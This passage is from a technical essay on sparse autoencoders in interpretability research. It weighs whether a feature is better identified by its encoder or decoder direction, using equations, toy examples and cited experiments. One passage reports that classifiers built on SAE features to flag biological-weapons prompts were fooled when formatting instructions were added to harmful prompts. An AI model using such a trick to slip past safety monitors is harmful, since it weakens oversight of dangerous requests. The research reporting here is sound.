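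In the SAEs with separate encoders, the absolute values of the interference terms summed to roughly 40–50% of the energy. Their signed sum was about 15–25%, because negative terms cancelled some of the positive ones. At the midpoints of these ranges, positive terms added about 32.5% of the energy and negative terms subtracted about 12.5%.

The larger figure, 40–50%, does not require any special arrangement of the decoders, because many tiny overlaps add up. If 40 active features had random directions in 768 dimensions and equal activations, the sizes of their interference terms would sum to about 112% of the energy. With exponentially distributed activations, which are more realistic, the sum would be about 56%. Random directions would not explain the positive net figure, because their positive and negative terms would cancel on average. It means that features which are active together tend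 to have decoders pointing partly the same way, but not that the overlap improves the reconstruction.

Costa and Tolooshams also found substantial interference in SAEs that another team had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, generally more than in the SAEs they had trained themselves. The other team trained for longer and used extra measures to revive inactive features. All of its SAEs had separate encoders, so they give no evidence about the effect of tying. Small SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits gave a similar result, with the least interference in the strictest version.

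Separate encoder directions affected accuracy much less than these changes suggest. The table shows the percentage of variance in the test activations that each SAE failed to reconstruct. The last column shows, for the SAEs with separate encoders, the percentage of features that were never active on the test tokens.

| SAE | Tied, no bias | Tied direction, free length and bias | Separate encoder, no bias | Inactive features, separate encoder |
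|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK | 11.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 12.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 5.41 |
| Matryoshka | 12.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.05 |
| JumpReLU | 10.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 17.62 |

A bias and a free length recovered nearly as much accuracy as separate directions did. An SAE's encoder and decoder directions can therefore differ even when an almost equally accurate SAE exists in which they are the same. The size of the angle between them is a poor guide to how much the SAE's accuracy depends on that difference.

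### Other influences on the angle

The training updates show why the angle also depends on things other than interference. For an input on which feature $i$ is active, the gradients of the loss with an L1 penalty are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot r)\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2 z_i\, r,$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error. Before the optimiser rescales them, updates to the encoder are multiples of the input and updates to the decoder are multiples of the error. The sparsity penalty directly affects only the encoder. When the feature is inactive, this loss gives neither vector an update.

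Initialization can therefore affect how far apart the two directions end up. Bricken and colleagues started from PyTorch's default random weights, which give cosines near zero, so training had to align the two vectors. In the Pythia experiment the encoder started as a copy of the decoder, so the vectors were parallel until training separated them. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) also started with parallel vectors in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, with one vector per abstract.

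The encoder's initial values persist most easily in directions where the inputs have almost no component, because the encoder gets almost no updates there. These remaining initial values barely affect the feature's activations, but they change the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions. If the trained part of the encoder pointed exactly along the decoder and the remaining part was perpendicular to it and equally long, the cosine would be 0.71 for reasons unrelated to cross-talk.

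This affects rarely active features most, since they get few updates. In the JumpReLU SAE with a separate encoder, 17.6% of features never became active on the test tokens. As a hypothetical example, if those features kept a starting cosine of 1 and all the others had a cosine of 0.5, the mean would be 0.59. If the starting vectors were independent and random instead, the inactive features would stay near 0 and the mean would be 0.41, with no change in the active features.

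In real SAEs, how often a feature is active is linked to how well its encoder and decoder vectors agree. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of extremely rare features, almost none of them interpretable, which they think is an artefact of training. In some SAEs this cluster overlapped in frequency with the ordinary features, but they could still separate the two groups by also using each feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. Their training procedure also periodically resets the encoder weights of inactive features to match inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Mean cosines from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies treat rare and inactive features in the same way.

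Even if a cosine came entirely from interference, we could not use it to determine which vector is closer to the concept's true direction. In the two-feature example, the decoder was the true direction and its cosine with the encoder was 0.8. But suppose an SAE has a feature for one concept and none for another that regularly accompanies it. The feature's decoder then includes part of the missing concept, while its encoder can still match the true direction. If the two concepts' true directions are perpendicular and the missing concept is present at 0.75 times the strength of the other, the cosine is again about 0.8.

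## The case for identifying a feature by its decoder direction

Researchers have treated the decoder direction as the feature since at least *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues describe the encoder as a linear approximation to stronger algorithms for computing the activations. Nanda argues that the encoder direction, which detects the feature, has to allow for other features, while the decoder direction, which represents it, does not. He therefore expects the decoder direction to be closer to the true direction.

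Nanda used decoder weights to measure how many neurons a typical feature spreads across. He found that about 4% of features are concentrated in a single neuron and another 4% in two to ten neurons, while the other 92% are spread widely. Encoder weights could give a different answer.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask, who worked in a research programme under Nanda, turned his view into a rule for deciding which features of a large SAE already existed in a smaller one. They counted a feature as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Their reason for using the decoder, in addition to Nanda's point about interference, was that it defines the feature's downstream impact.

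This claim differs from Nanda's. He expects the decoder to approximate a direction that the language model itself uses, whereas Bussmann and Leask refer to what happens when the SAE's feature is active. The two claims need separate support because a vector can have a clear effect on a model without being one of the model's own units.

### What the feature contributes

The simplest argument for the decoder is that the reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions weighted by the activations, and the encoder affects the reconstruction only through those activations. Replacing the encoder with a lookup table that returned the same activations would leave every reconstruction unchanged, but changing $d_i$ changes the reconstruction of every input on which the feature is active. If "the feature" means what the unit contributes to the reconstruction, its direction is $d_i$.

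A unit's decoder direction is, by construction, what the unit contributes to the reconstruction, even in a bad dictionary. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a dictionary of random vectors reconstructed activations very poorly, but each vector was still exactly what its unit contributed. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary from the language model's own activation vectors, adding those that the existing dictionary approximates worst. The argument also applies to these entries, even though each is a complete activation vector, which may well combine many concepts.

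So we can't tell from this argument whether the model treats $d_i$ as a unit. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are just a convenient description. But they take the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any single model.

### What interventions change

Ablation and steering, which subtract or add a multiple of $d_i$, also favour the decoder. Let $f$ be any output of the model, such as the logit of one token. For a small change, the effect of ablation on $f$ is approximately

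$$-z_i\, \nabla f(x) \cdot d_i .$$

The encoder determines only $z_i$, which scales the effects on all outputs equally. For a given input, which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses depends on $d_i$. When $z_i$ changes by a large amount, the size of the change can also affect this pattern because later layers are nonlinear, but the activations still move along $d_i$.

In steering, the experimenter sets how much of the decoder direction to add, and the encoder has no role. For example, Google DeepMind made GPT-2 XL write angrier text by adding one feature's decoder direction at just over 30 times the feature's strength in the SAE's reconstruction.

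A successful intervention shows that the model responds to $d_i$, which is weaker than showing that it uses $d_i$ as a unit. Suppose a decoder direction mixes the true directions of two concepts, $d_i = g_1 + 0.5\,g_2$. For a small steering step, the effect on $f$ is then proportional to

$$\nabla f(x) \cdot g_1 + 0.5\, \nabla f(x) \cdot g_2 .$$

An experimenter who checked only for the first concept would find that steering worked and might miss the second. The experimenter also chose to move the activations along $d_i$, and adding the encoder direction would change the output too.

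Another problem with identifying features by their downstream impact is that part of a decoder direction may have no such impact. The MLP layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, and a fixed matrix maps them to a vector of 128 numbers, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on anything later in the model. A random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length in those dimensions.

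The SAE's loss penalises errors in directions that have no downstream effect just as much as errors in any other direction. So although a feature's decoder direction determines its downstream effect, two features with quite different decoder directions could have identical effects. SAEs trained on the residual stream avoid this particular problem.

### Whether the decoder stays the same as the dictionary grows

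A concept's true direction does not depend on which other concepts an SAE has learned. If the decoder direction matches it, adding features to the dictionary should not change the decoder direction, but the ideal encoder direction has to change, as it did when adding a third feature lowered the encoder's cosine with the decoder from 0.8 to 0.69. The decoder direction is therefore an attractive identifier, because we would not want a feature to count as a different one just because someone trained a larger SAE.

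Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested whether real decoders stay fixed. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 features and continued training for another 250 million. They also trained the original SAEs for the same extra time without the added features, to separate the effect of those features from that of further training.

The next test measured how far each old decoder direction had shifted within the space spanned by the new ones, then subtracted its shift within the space spanned by 64 random directions. If the additions had no effect, the average result would be about zero. On Gemma-2-2B, the average did not reach zero for any SAE, at any size from 128 to 65,536 features. The shifts were much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer.

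In one case, the single feature added to an SAE with 8,192 features was active on references to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction was active on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Its decoder had apparently included part of the stylesheet direction while the SAE had no separate feature for it.

Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*. They reproduced it with a one-feature SAE and two perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the decoder learned only one of them. When the second concept accompanied a fifth of the first's occurrences and never occurred without it, the decoder's cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first.

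The reconstruction loss favours that mixture. If we ignore the bias and the sparsity penalty, the single direction with the lowest squared error is proportional to $g_1 + 0.24\,g_2$. An SAE with a feature for each concept recovered both, even when the concepts were correlated.

An SAE with enough features can still learn decoder directions that mix concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model in which two of five concepts are active on average, but the SAE allows only 1.8 active features. When one concept was positively correlated with the other four, the decoder directions for those four gained some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they gained some of the opposite direction, and when there was no correlation, they did not mix.

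The stability argument therefore holds for an SAE that has found the true directions. Real SAEs probably don't fully meet that condition, because even very large ones seem to miss concepts, and most concepts in text are probably correlated with others. But these results don't show that encoders are any more stable. Hedging affects both vectors about equally, and absorption also moves the encoder. When a new feature takes over some of a general feature's inputs, the general feature's encoder rotates away from those inputs while its decoder stays the same. Chanin and colleagues measured decoders to keep absorption from affecting their result.

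Synthetic data allow a more direct test because the true directions are known. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated data with 10 concepts active at a time. With 100 concepts in total, a TopK SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49% of the features its encoder activated stood for concepts that were present. This is good evidence for Nanda's view, at least for TopK SAEs. Other kinds of SAE found less accurate directions.

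With 5,000 concepts, the cosines fell to between 0.2 and 0.35. That test used only 5,000 training examples, so each concept was active in about 10 of them, while SAEs for language models train on millions or billions of activation vectors. The result shows that a decoder can be badly wrong, but it doesn't measure the error in the decoders of large, well-trained SAEs.

### Dictionaries without encoders

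The vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked with dictionaries that had no encoder at all. In their method, sparse coding, each input has its own optimisation problem. With the requirement that activations cannot be negative, as in an SAE, it is

$$z(x) = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where $D$ holds the decoder directions as columns. Learning a dictionary means alternating between solving this problem and adjusting $D$ to reduce the error. There is no $w_i$ at any stage, which suggests that an encoder is a way of computing activations quickly and not part of what a feature is.

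A simple algorithm starts with all activations at zero. It takes the dot product of each decoder direction with the part of $x$ not yet explained, moves the activations by a fraction of these scores, sets any negative ones to zero and repeats. (With a sparsity penalty, it also subtracts a small constant each time.)

In the earlier example with two overlapping features, the correct activations are 1 and 0.5. With no penalty and a fraction of 0.625, the first step gives 0.81 and 0.69, the second gives 0.86 and 0.64, and the tenth gives 0.99 and 0.51. Every step uses the decoder directions as the detectors. Repeated subtraction removes the cross-talk that an SAE has to remove in a single step, with a separate encoder direction.

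The amortisation gap is the extra loss from computing activations in that single step instead of optimising them for each input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal set of activations for every input.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, with a million concepts and 100 active at a time, recovering the activations takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, leaving out constant factors. A typical language model has about 4,096 dimensions. A dictionary could therefore be correct even if no set of linear detectors could recover the activations accurately.

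### Replacing the encoder

Google DeepMind tested this idea by keeping the decoder directions of trained SAEs and replacing the encoders with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. The algorithm repeatedly picks the decoder direction that best matches the unexplained part of the input, then adjusts the activations of all the features picked so far. For the same number of active features, its reconstructions preserved more of the language model's predictive accuracy than those from the original encoders.

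The dictionary's quality was also separate from the encoder's. The best dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active features per token, and it remained the best even when gradient pursuit could use far fewer features.

A better way of computing activations helps only when the decoder directions are right. In the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, most SAEs' activations had correlations of only about 0.15 to 0.4 with the true activations, and optimising them for each input barely improved this. The exception was the TopK SAE with few concepts, which had an accurate dictionary and reached about 0.87 with optimised activations. A dictionary learned by sparse coding reached about 0.75 to 0.95.

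O'Neill and colleagues also compared three methods on the activations of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens and 16,896 features for each. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o describe 500 features per method and then use each description to predict where the feature would be active. The last column gives the median score, where 1 is perfect.

| How the activations are computed | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Features never active | Interpretability |
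|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard SAE encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The count for sparse coding treats activations below 0.00001 as zero, and O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised that method for the scale of the experiment. They could not explain why the hidden layer raised interpretability so much.

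Unlike Google DeepMind, they trained a new dictionary with each method, so the table does not isolate the encoder's effect. It suggests a weakness in the argument that encoders are dispensable, since the choice of encoder can affect which decoder directions training finds. This is clearer in their synthetic data, where sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer each recovered the true directions about 10% better than the standard SAE when the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the activations.

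We can discard and recompute the decoder as well as the encoder, since least squares can recover the best decoder directions from the encoder's activations. So being able to recompute one of the two vectors doesn't show that the other is the feature.

Another objection is that optimisation might find features that the language model itself cannot use, which is why Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a model's activations come from many layers of computation. Google DeepMind saw less risk in its own test, which took the dictionary from an ordinary SAE and changed only the feature activations.

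With a fixed dictionary, the method used to compute activations still affects when a feature is active. Google DeepMind plotted one feature's activations under gradient pursuit against those from its original encoder. The two agreed well when the feature was strongly active but had almost no correlation when it was weakly active. The team inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, so it is unclear which method's weak activations are more meaningful. Both methods used the same decoder direction, so that direction alone cannot determine which inputs activate a feature.

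## The case for the encoder direction, and for using both

Most labels for SAE features describe the inputs that activate the feature. The encoder direction, the bias and the activation rule determine which inputs those are, so people don't need the decoder to write such a label or to use the feature to detect a concept in new text. Both uses are good reasons to count the encoder as part of the feature. They are weaker reasons to identify a feature by its encoder vector, because the vector alone does not determine when the feature is active.

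### Labelling features and detecting concepts

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of feature label, both written by a language model. One kind was based, as usual, on the passages that most activate the feature, and the other on the top and bottom tokens of its logit lens. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with each of two others, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

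Labels from activating text did better than labels from the decoder on the input test, but worse on the output test. For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the success rates on the output test were 49.2% for activating text and 56.5% for the decoder. The input test measures activations, so it favours labels made from activations. But most people who use a label to find out what a piece of text contains want the label to describe when the feature activates.

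Monitoring is a more practical case. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the feature activations $z_i$ to recognise prompts about biological weapons. The encoder computes these activations, so once the SAE was trained, the classifiers' predictions did not depend on the decoder.

The classifiers did about as well as ones trained directly on the model's activation vectors. They did better on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, scoring 0.96 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The features also helped the team find a flaw in the training data. One feature, active on formatting instructions for academic papers, counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When the team added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier labeled them harmless almost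 every time.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues presented these results as preliminary. One reason for caution is that a classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error performed about as well as the others, so much of the relevant information was also available outside the features.

### The region of inputs that activates a feature

The encoder vector's contribution to detection depends on the activation rule. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out a feature's receptive field, the set of inputs on which the feature is active.

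With ReLU, feature $i$ is active when

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0 .$$

This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The encoder direction is perpendicular to the boundary, and the bias sets the boundary's position. For the made-up feature with $w = (0.9, -0.4)$ and $b = -0.2$, the boundary is a line about 0.2 from the origin. JumpReLU also gives a half-space, with the feature's threshold replacing zero on the right-hand side of the inequality.

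TopK is more complicated because features compete. Let $M$ be a set of $k$ features. These are the active ones when each of them scores at least as high as every feature outside the set:

$$(w_m - w_q) \cdot x \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } m \in M,\ q \notin M .$$

Most versions also set negative scores to zero. Each inequality has a flat boundary perpendicular to the difference between two encoder vectors. Together, the boundaries enclose a pyramid that starts at the origin and widens without end. If the SAE subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding, the tip is at $b_{\text{dec}}$ instead. A feature's full region is the union of the pyramids for all the active sets that include it.

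For example, suppose $k = 1$ and two features have encoder vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. On the input $(1, 0.4)$ they score 1 and 0.92, so feature 1 is active. On the input $(1, 0.6)$ feature 1 still scores 1, but feature 2 scores 1.08, so feature 1 is off. Without feature 2, feature 1 would be active on both inputs.

The shape of the region where a feature is active limits which concepts it can detect, whatever its encoder vector. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur et al., 2025) reports an experiment with six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three far clusters form a triangle with the near clusters inside it, so any half-space that contains the centre of a near cluster also contains the centre of a far one. As a result, no feature in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs was active on a near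 cluster alone. TopK SAEs can in principle separate clusters by angle, but they also had difficulty.

They also designed an SAE that scores an input by its squared distance from $w_i$ instead of by a dot product. The encoder vector is then a location, so its direction alone no longer determines what the feature detects.

### Why the encoder vector is not enough

Even with an ordinary ReLU, two features with the same encoder vector can be active on very different inputs if their biases differ. If a concept adds between 0 and 3 to the score, a feature with a bias of −0.2 is active nearly every time the concept appears, while a feature with a bias of −2 is active only when the concept appears most strongly. Someone labelling the second feature from its activating text might reasonably give it a narrower description.

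Naihin and Stambler (2026) point out in *Size Doesn't Matter* that a dot product grows with the length of $x$ as well as with its alignment to the encoder. With an encoder vector of length 1, an input of length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.5, while a perfectly aligned input of length 1 scores 1. The conference version of the paper explains that this affects BatchTopK, which selects features by comparing scores across many tokens. A long activation vector raises all of a token's scores, so its features displace those of other tokens. Whether a feature is active on one token can then depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

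A less obvious problem is that cosine similarity gives every direction in the space equal weight, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. We can split a feature's score into a fixed part and a varying part, as *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for SAEs at the start of training. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector, then

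$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = (w_i \cdot \mu + b_i) + w_i \cdot (x - \mu) .$$

The first part is the same for every input. If the data hardly vary along some direction, the encoder's component in that direction contributes almost nothing to the second part. That component therefore does little more than shift the score by a constant, which the bias can cancel.

Two encoder vectors can therefore point in different directions but produce the same activations. Suppose both have the same component of length 1 along a direction in which the data vary. Each also has a component of length 2 along a direction in which the data are constant, and these two constant directions are perpendicular. The cosine between the encoder vectors is only 0.2, but with suitable biases the two features have the same activation on every input. The initial values that training leaves in the encoder can produce such differences.

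Two encoder vectors can also have a high cosine similarity but uncorrelated scores. Suppose they share a component of length 3 along a direction in which the data are constant, and each also has a component of length 1. If the shorter components are perpendicular to the shared one and to each other, and the data vary independently along them, the cosine is 0.9 and the scores are uncorrelated.

For scores before the activation rule, the correct comparison weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores of features $i$ and $j$ is

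$$\frac{w_i^{\top} \Sigma_x w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^{\top} \Sigma_x w_i)(w_j^{\top} \Sigma_x w_j)}} .$$

This equals the ordinary cosine for every pair of encoder vectors only if the data spread equally in all directions.

Language model activations can be very far from that. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, because of extremely large values in the activations. If the remaining 0.1% were spread evenly over the other directions of a 768-dimensional space, the standard deviation along that one direction would be about 875 times that along any other. An encoder component along it would affect the score about 875 times as much as an equally long component elsewhere, but both would count equally in the cosine. Most models are probably less extreme, and nobody seems to have measured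 how much this distorts encoder cosines in practice.

To find out whether two features detect the same thing, it is therefore better to run both SAEs on the same text and compare activations. One measure, which Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use, is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\, \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}} .$$

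This measure is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. It includes the effects of the bias, the competition and the spread of the data. But the result depends on the choice of text. In a small experiment, Suvorikova and colleagues found that disagreement among the same five SAEs was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. In three larger models, they found no clear difference between the two topics.

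No published work appears to argue that the cosine between encoder vectors is enough to establish whether two features are the same. Researchers who compare encoder vectors across SAEs generally compare decoder vectors too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, check whether both vectors match a feature to the same counterpart in the other SAE, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also requires both cosines to exceed a threshold.

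### Treating a feature as a pair

We can use both the encoder and the decoder to identify a feature. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, one feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

They also read the two kinds of label for 100 features in Gemma Scope, choosing labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the decoder label was a more general version of the other label. For the remaining 13, the two labels had no clear relation. For Gemma-2, labels based on both kinds of evidence scored 6–10% higher on both tests than labels from the best method that used only one.

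There are two ways to define the pair. Suvorikova and colleagues combine the decoder direction with the activation $z_i$ as a function of the input. They prove that neither constrains the other, even in SAEs that reconstruct their inputs perfectly. For instance, two features could have the same decoder direction while one is active only on English text and the other only on French. Or two features could always be active together at the same strength but have perpendicular decoder directions.

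They also show how the halves combine. Suppose the rest of the language model acts on the activations as a fixed matrix $J$. The similarity between the effects of ablating features $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\rho_{ij} \cdot \cos(J d_i,\, J d_j) .$$

If two features have identical decoder directions but an activation similarity of 0.3, their effects have a similarity of 0.3. Features that are active on different inputs therefore have dissimilar effects, even if their decoder directions match perfectly. Real models are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately for them, and only for small contributions.

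Liu and Deng define the pair as the encoder vector and the decoder vector. In their account, the encoder reads from the residual stream and the decoder writes to it. This definition is convenient because both vectors are available without running the model on any text. But it leaves out the bias and the activation rule, so it doesn't determine when the feature is active.

### Reading tokens from each vector

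Liu and Deng use the model's vocabulary to read each vector. At the start of a run, the model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix $W_E$. Every later layer adds to that vector, so at any point in the residual stream $x$ is the token's embedding plus whatever the earlier layers have added. A feature's score therefore includes the dot product of $w_i$ with the token's embedding. Computing this for the whole vocabulary gives the encoder projection:

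$$W_E\, w_i .$$

In the encoder projection, the tokens with the highest values are those whose embeddings contribute most to activating the feature. The decoder projection is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation to $d_i$ and then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$.

The encoder projection ignores what earlier layers have added to $x$, which matters more at deeper layers. The decoder projection uses the logit lens, which skips the later layers. We should therefore expect the encoder projection to work best near the start of a model and the decoder projection near the end.

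Liu and Deng counted the features whose top tokens form a coherent group. A feature qualified if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominated the scores. One qualifying feature in Gemma-2-9B had top tokens such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Each cutoff was the median value in one chosen layer, an early layer for the encoder and a layer two thirds of the way through for the decoder. Because the cutoffs differ, the trends across layers are more informative than a comparison of the encoder and decoder rates.

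| Model | Decoder projection, mean | Encoder projection, mean | Trend from first layer to last |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | Both high, then low, then high |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | Both high, then low, then high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | Decoder rises from near 0 to over 50%; encoder starts high and is negligible after the first third |

The Llama result is the main evidence for keeping both vectors. Someone who looked only at the decoder would conclude that almost no feature in the early layers stands for a recognisable group of tokens, but the encoder projection shows that many do. The rates for the two projections cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%, so most features in the middle of the model remain unreadable even with both projections.

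The Gemma models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, and their SAEs have fairly similar encoder and decoder vectors. The two projections were therefore bound to give similar results, which are weak evidence about whether the encoder adds anything.

In Llama, the input embedding matrix and the output matrix are different, so switching from the decoder projection to the encoder projection changes both the vector and the matrix. Either change could explain the contrast between the two projections. Pairing the decoder vector with the input embeddings, and the encoder vector with the output matrix, would help separate the two explanations.

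Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already tried all four combinations while choosing a labelling method. The table shows the share of labels that passed their input test, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Vector and matrix | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 features | GPT-2 Small, 24 features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decoder, output matrix | 0.27 (0.17–0.39) | 0.29 (0.12–0.50) |
| Encoder, output matrix | 0.14 (0.06–0.25) | 0.25 (0.12–0.46) |
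| Decoder, input embeddings | 0.20 (0.11–0.31) | 0.25 (0.08–0.46) |
| Encoder, input embeddings | 0.16 (0.08–0.27) | 0.21 (0.08–0.42) |

They dropped the encoder because it generally scored worse. Those scores count against the encoder, especially since the test was about inputs, where it should have an advantage. But the intervals overlap heavily, and when they repeated the first combination on 320 Llama features, the score fell from 0.27 to 0.14, a change as large as the gap between decoder and encoder in the table. An average over all layers could also hide the success of a method that works only in the early ones. If the 64 Llama features were spread evenly through the model, only about 21 came from the first third, where Liu and Deng found the encoder readable.

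Liu and Deng's evidence for the encoder projection is also limited. They asked a language model whether a feature's top five tokens shared one coherent meaning, and its answers agreed well with their classification. This confirms that the tokens belong together, but not that they activate the feature. Their ablations can't test whether the tokens activate it either, because ablation removes what the decoder adds once the feature is active. The encoder pattern was also more sensitive to the choice of cutoffs than the decoder pattern.

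Results from layer 4 of Llama offer some indirect support. The features that passed the encoder test there also had larger attention weights, which measure their part in how the next layer moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng computed these weights from the decoder vectors, so the encoder test picked out features that also differed from the rest in their decoder vectors.

A direct test would put the predicted tokens into prompts and check whether the feature becomes active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with tokens from the decoder side. For each of 1,850 Gemma-2-2B features that a public database listed as never active, they tried up to 1,600 prompts based on the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt with only the beginning-of-text marker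 and one token was enough.

Tokens from the decoder can therefore help find activating inputs that a search through ordinary text has missed. But with so many attempts per feature, some of the successes may be luck, so a fair comparison would need the same number of prompts made from random tokens. Also testing prompts made from the encoder's top tokens would show whether the encoder projection predicts activating inputs better than the decoder projection does.

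## When the decoder direction contains other features, and whether tying the weights helps

Nanda's case for using the decoder rests on the assumption that only the encoder has to allow for other features. That assumption fails when one concept never occurs without another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE with a feature for each of these concepts can add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder of the "short" feature, and the encoder of the "starts with S" feature can then leave that feature off whenever the word is "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *absorption* in *A is for Absorption*.

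### Absorption in two dimensions

Suppose a general concept has the true direction $p = (1, 0)$ and a specific concept has the true direction $c = (0, 1)$. Each has strength 1 when present, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. The only nonzero inputs are then $p$ and $p + c = (1, 1)$.

The obvious SAE uses $p$ as both the encoder and decoder direction of feature 1, and $c$ as both directions of feature 2. It reconstructs every input perfectly. On the input $p + c$, both features have activation 1, so their activations sum to 2 and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.

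The absorbed solution is

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad w_1 = (1, -1), \quad w_2 = (0, \sqrt{2}).$$

On $p$, feature 1 has activation 1 and feature 2 has activation 0, so the reconstruction is $(1, 0)$. On $p + c$, feature 1 has activation $1 - 1 = 0$ and feature 2 has activation $\sqrt{2}$, so the reconstruction is $\sqrt{2}\,d_2 = (1, 1)$. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one feature is active and the sum of activations has fallen from 2 to 1.41. No SAE with decoders of length 1 can reconstruct $(1, 1)$ exactly with a smaller sum, because the activations must add up to at least the length of the input.

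| Feature | Decoder's cosine with its concept | Encoder's cosine with its concept |
|---|---:|---:|
| General ($p$) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Specific ($c$) | 0.71 | 1 |

So neither vector is always nearer the true direction. The decoder is right only for the general feature, and the encoder only for the specific one. Comparing a feature's two vectors doesn't show which is right, because their cosine is 0.71 for both features.

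The two encoders are also the dual directions of the two decoders, because $w_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$ and $w_2 \cdot d_1 = 0$. An SAE trained on two concepts whose true directions overlap by 0.71 could end up with the same four vectors. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry between encoder and decoder might help to detect absorption, though they add that it may have other causes. In this example, we can't distinguish absorption from a real overlap using the vectors alone. We can if we also have the activations and know which concepts are present, because when both are present, feature 1 stays active with a real overlap but switches off with absorption.

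Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues prove their result for a family of solutions in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the specific feature absorbs. The general feature's encoder is $p - \delta c$ and the specific feature's decoder is $c + \delta p$. Every solution reconstructs perfectly, and the sum of activations on $p + c$ is $2 - \delta$. If we rescale the decoders to length 1, the sum becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ rises.

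When $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, both features are active on $p + c$, their decoders overlap, and each encoder scores 0 on the other's decoder. Costa and Tolooshams measured a similar pattern in features that are often active together, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the decoders overlap because the language model's own directions overlap or because of absorption.

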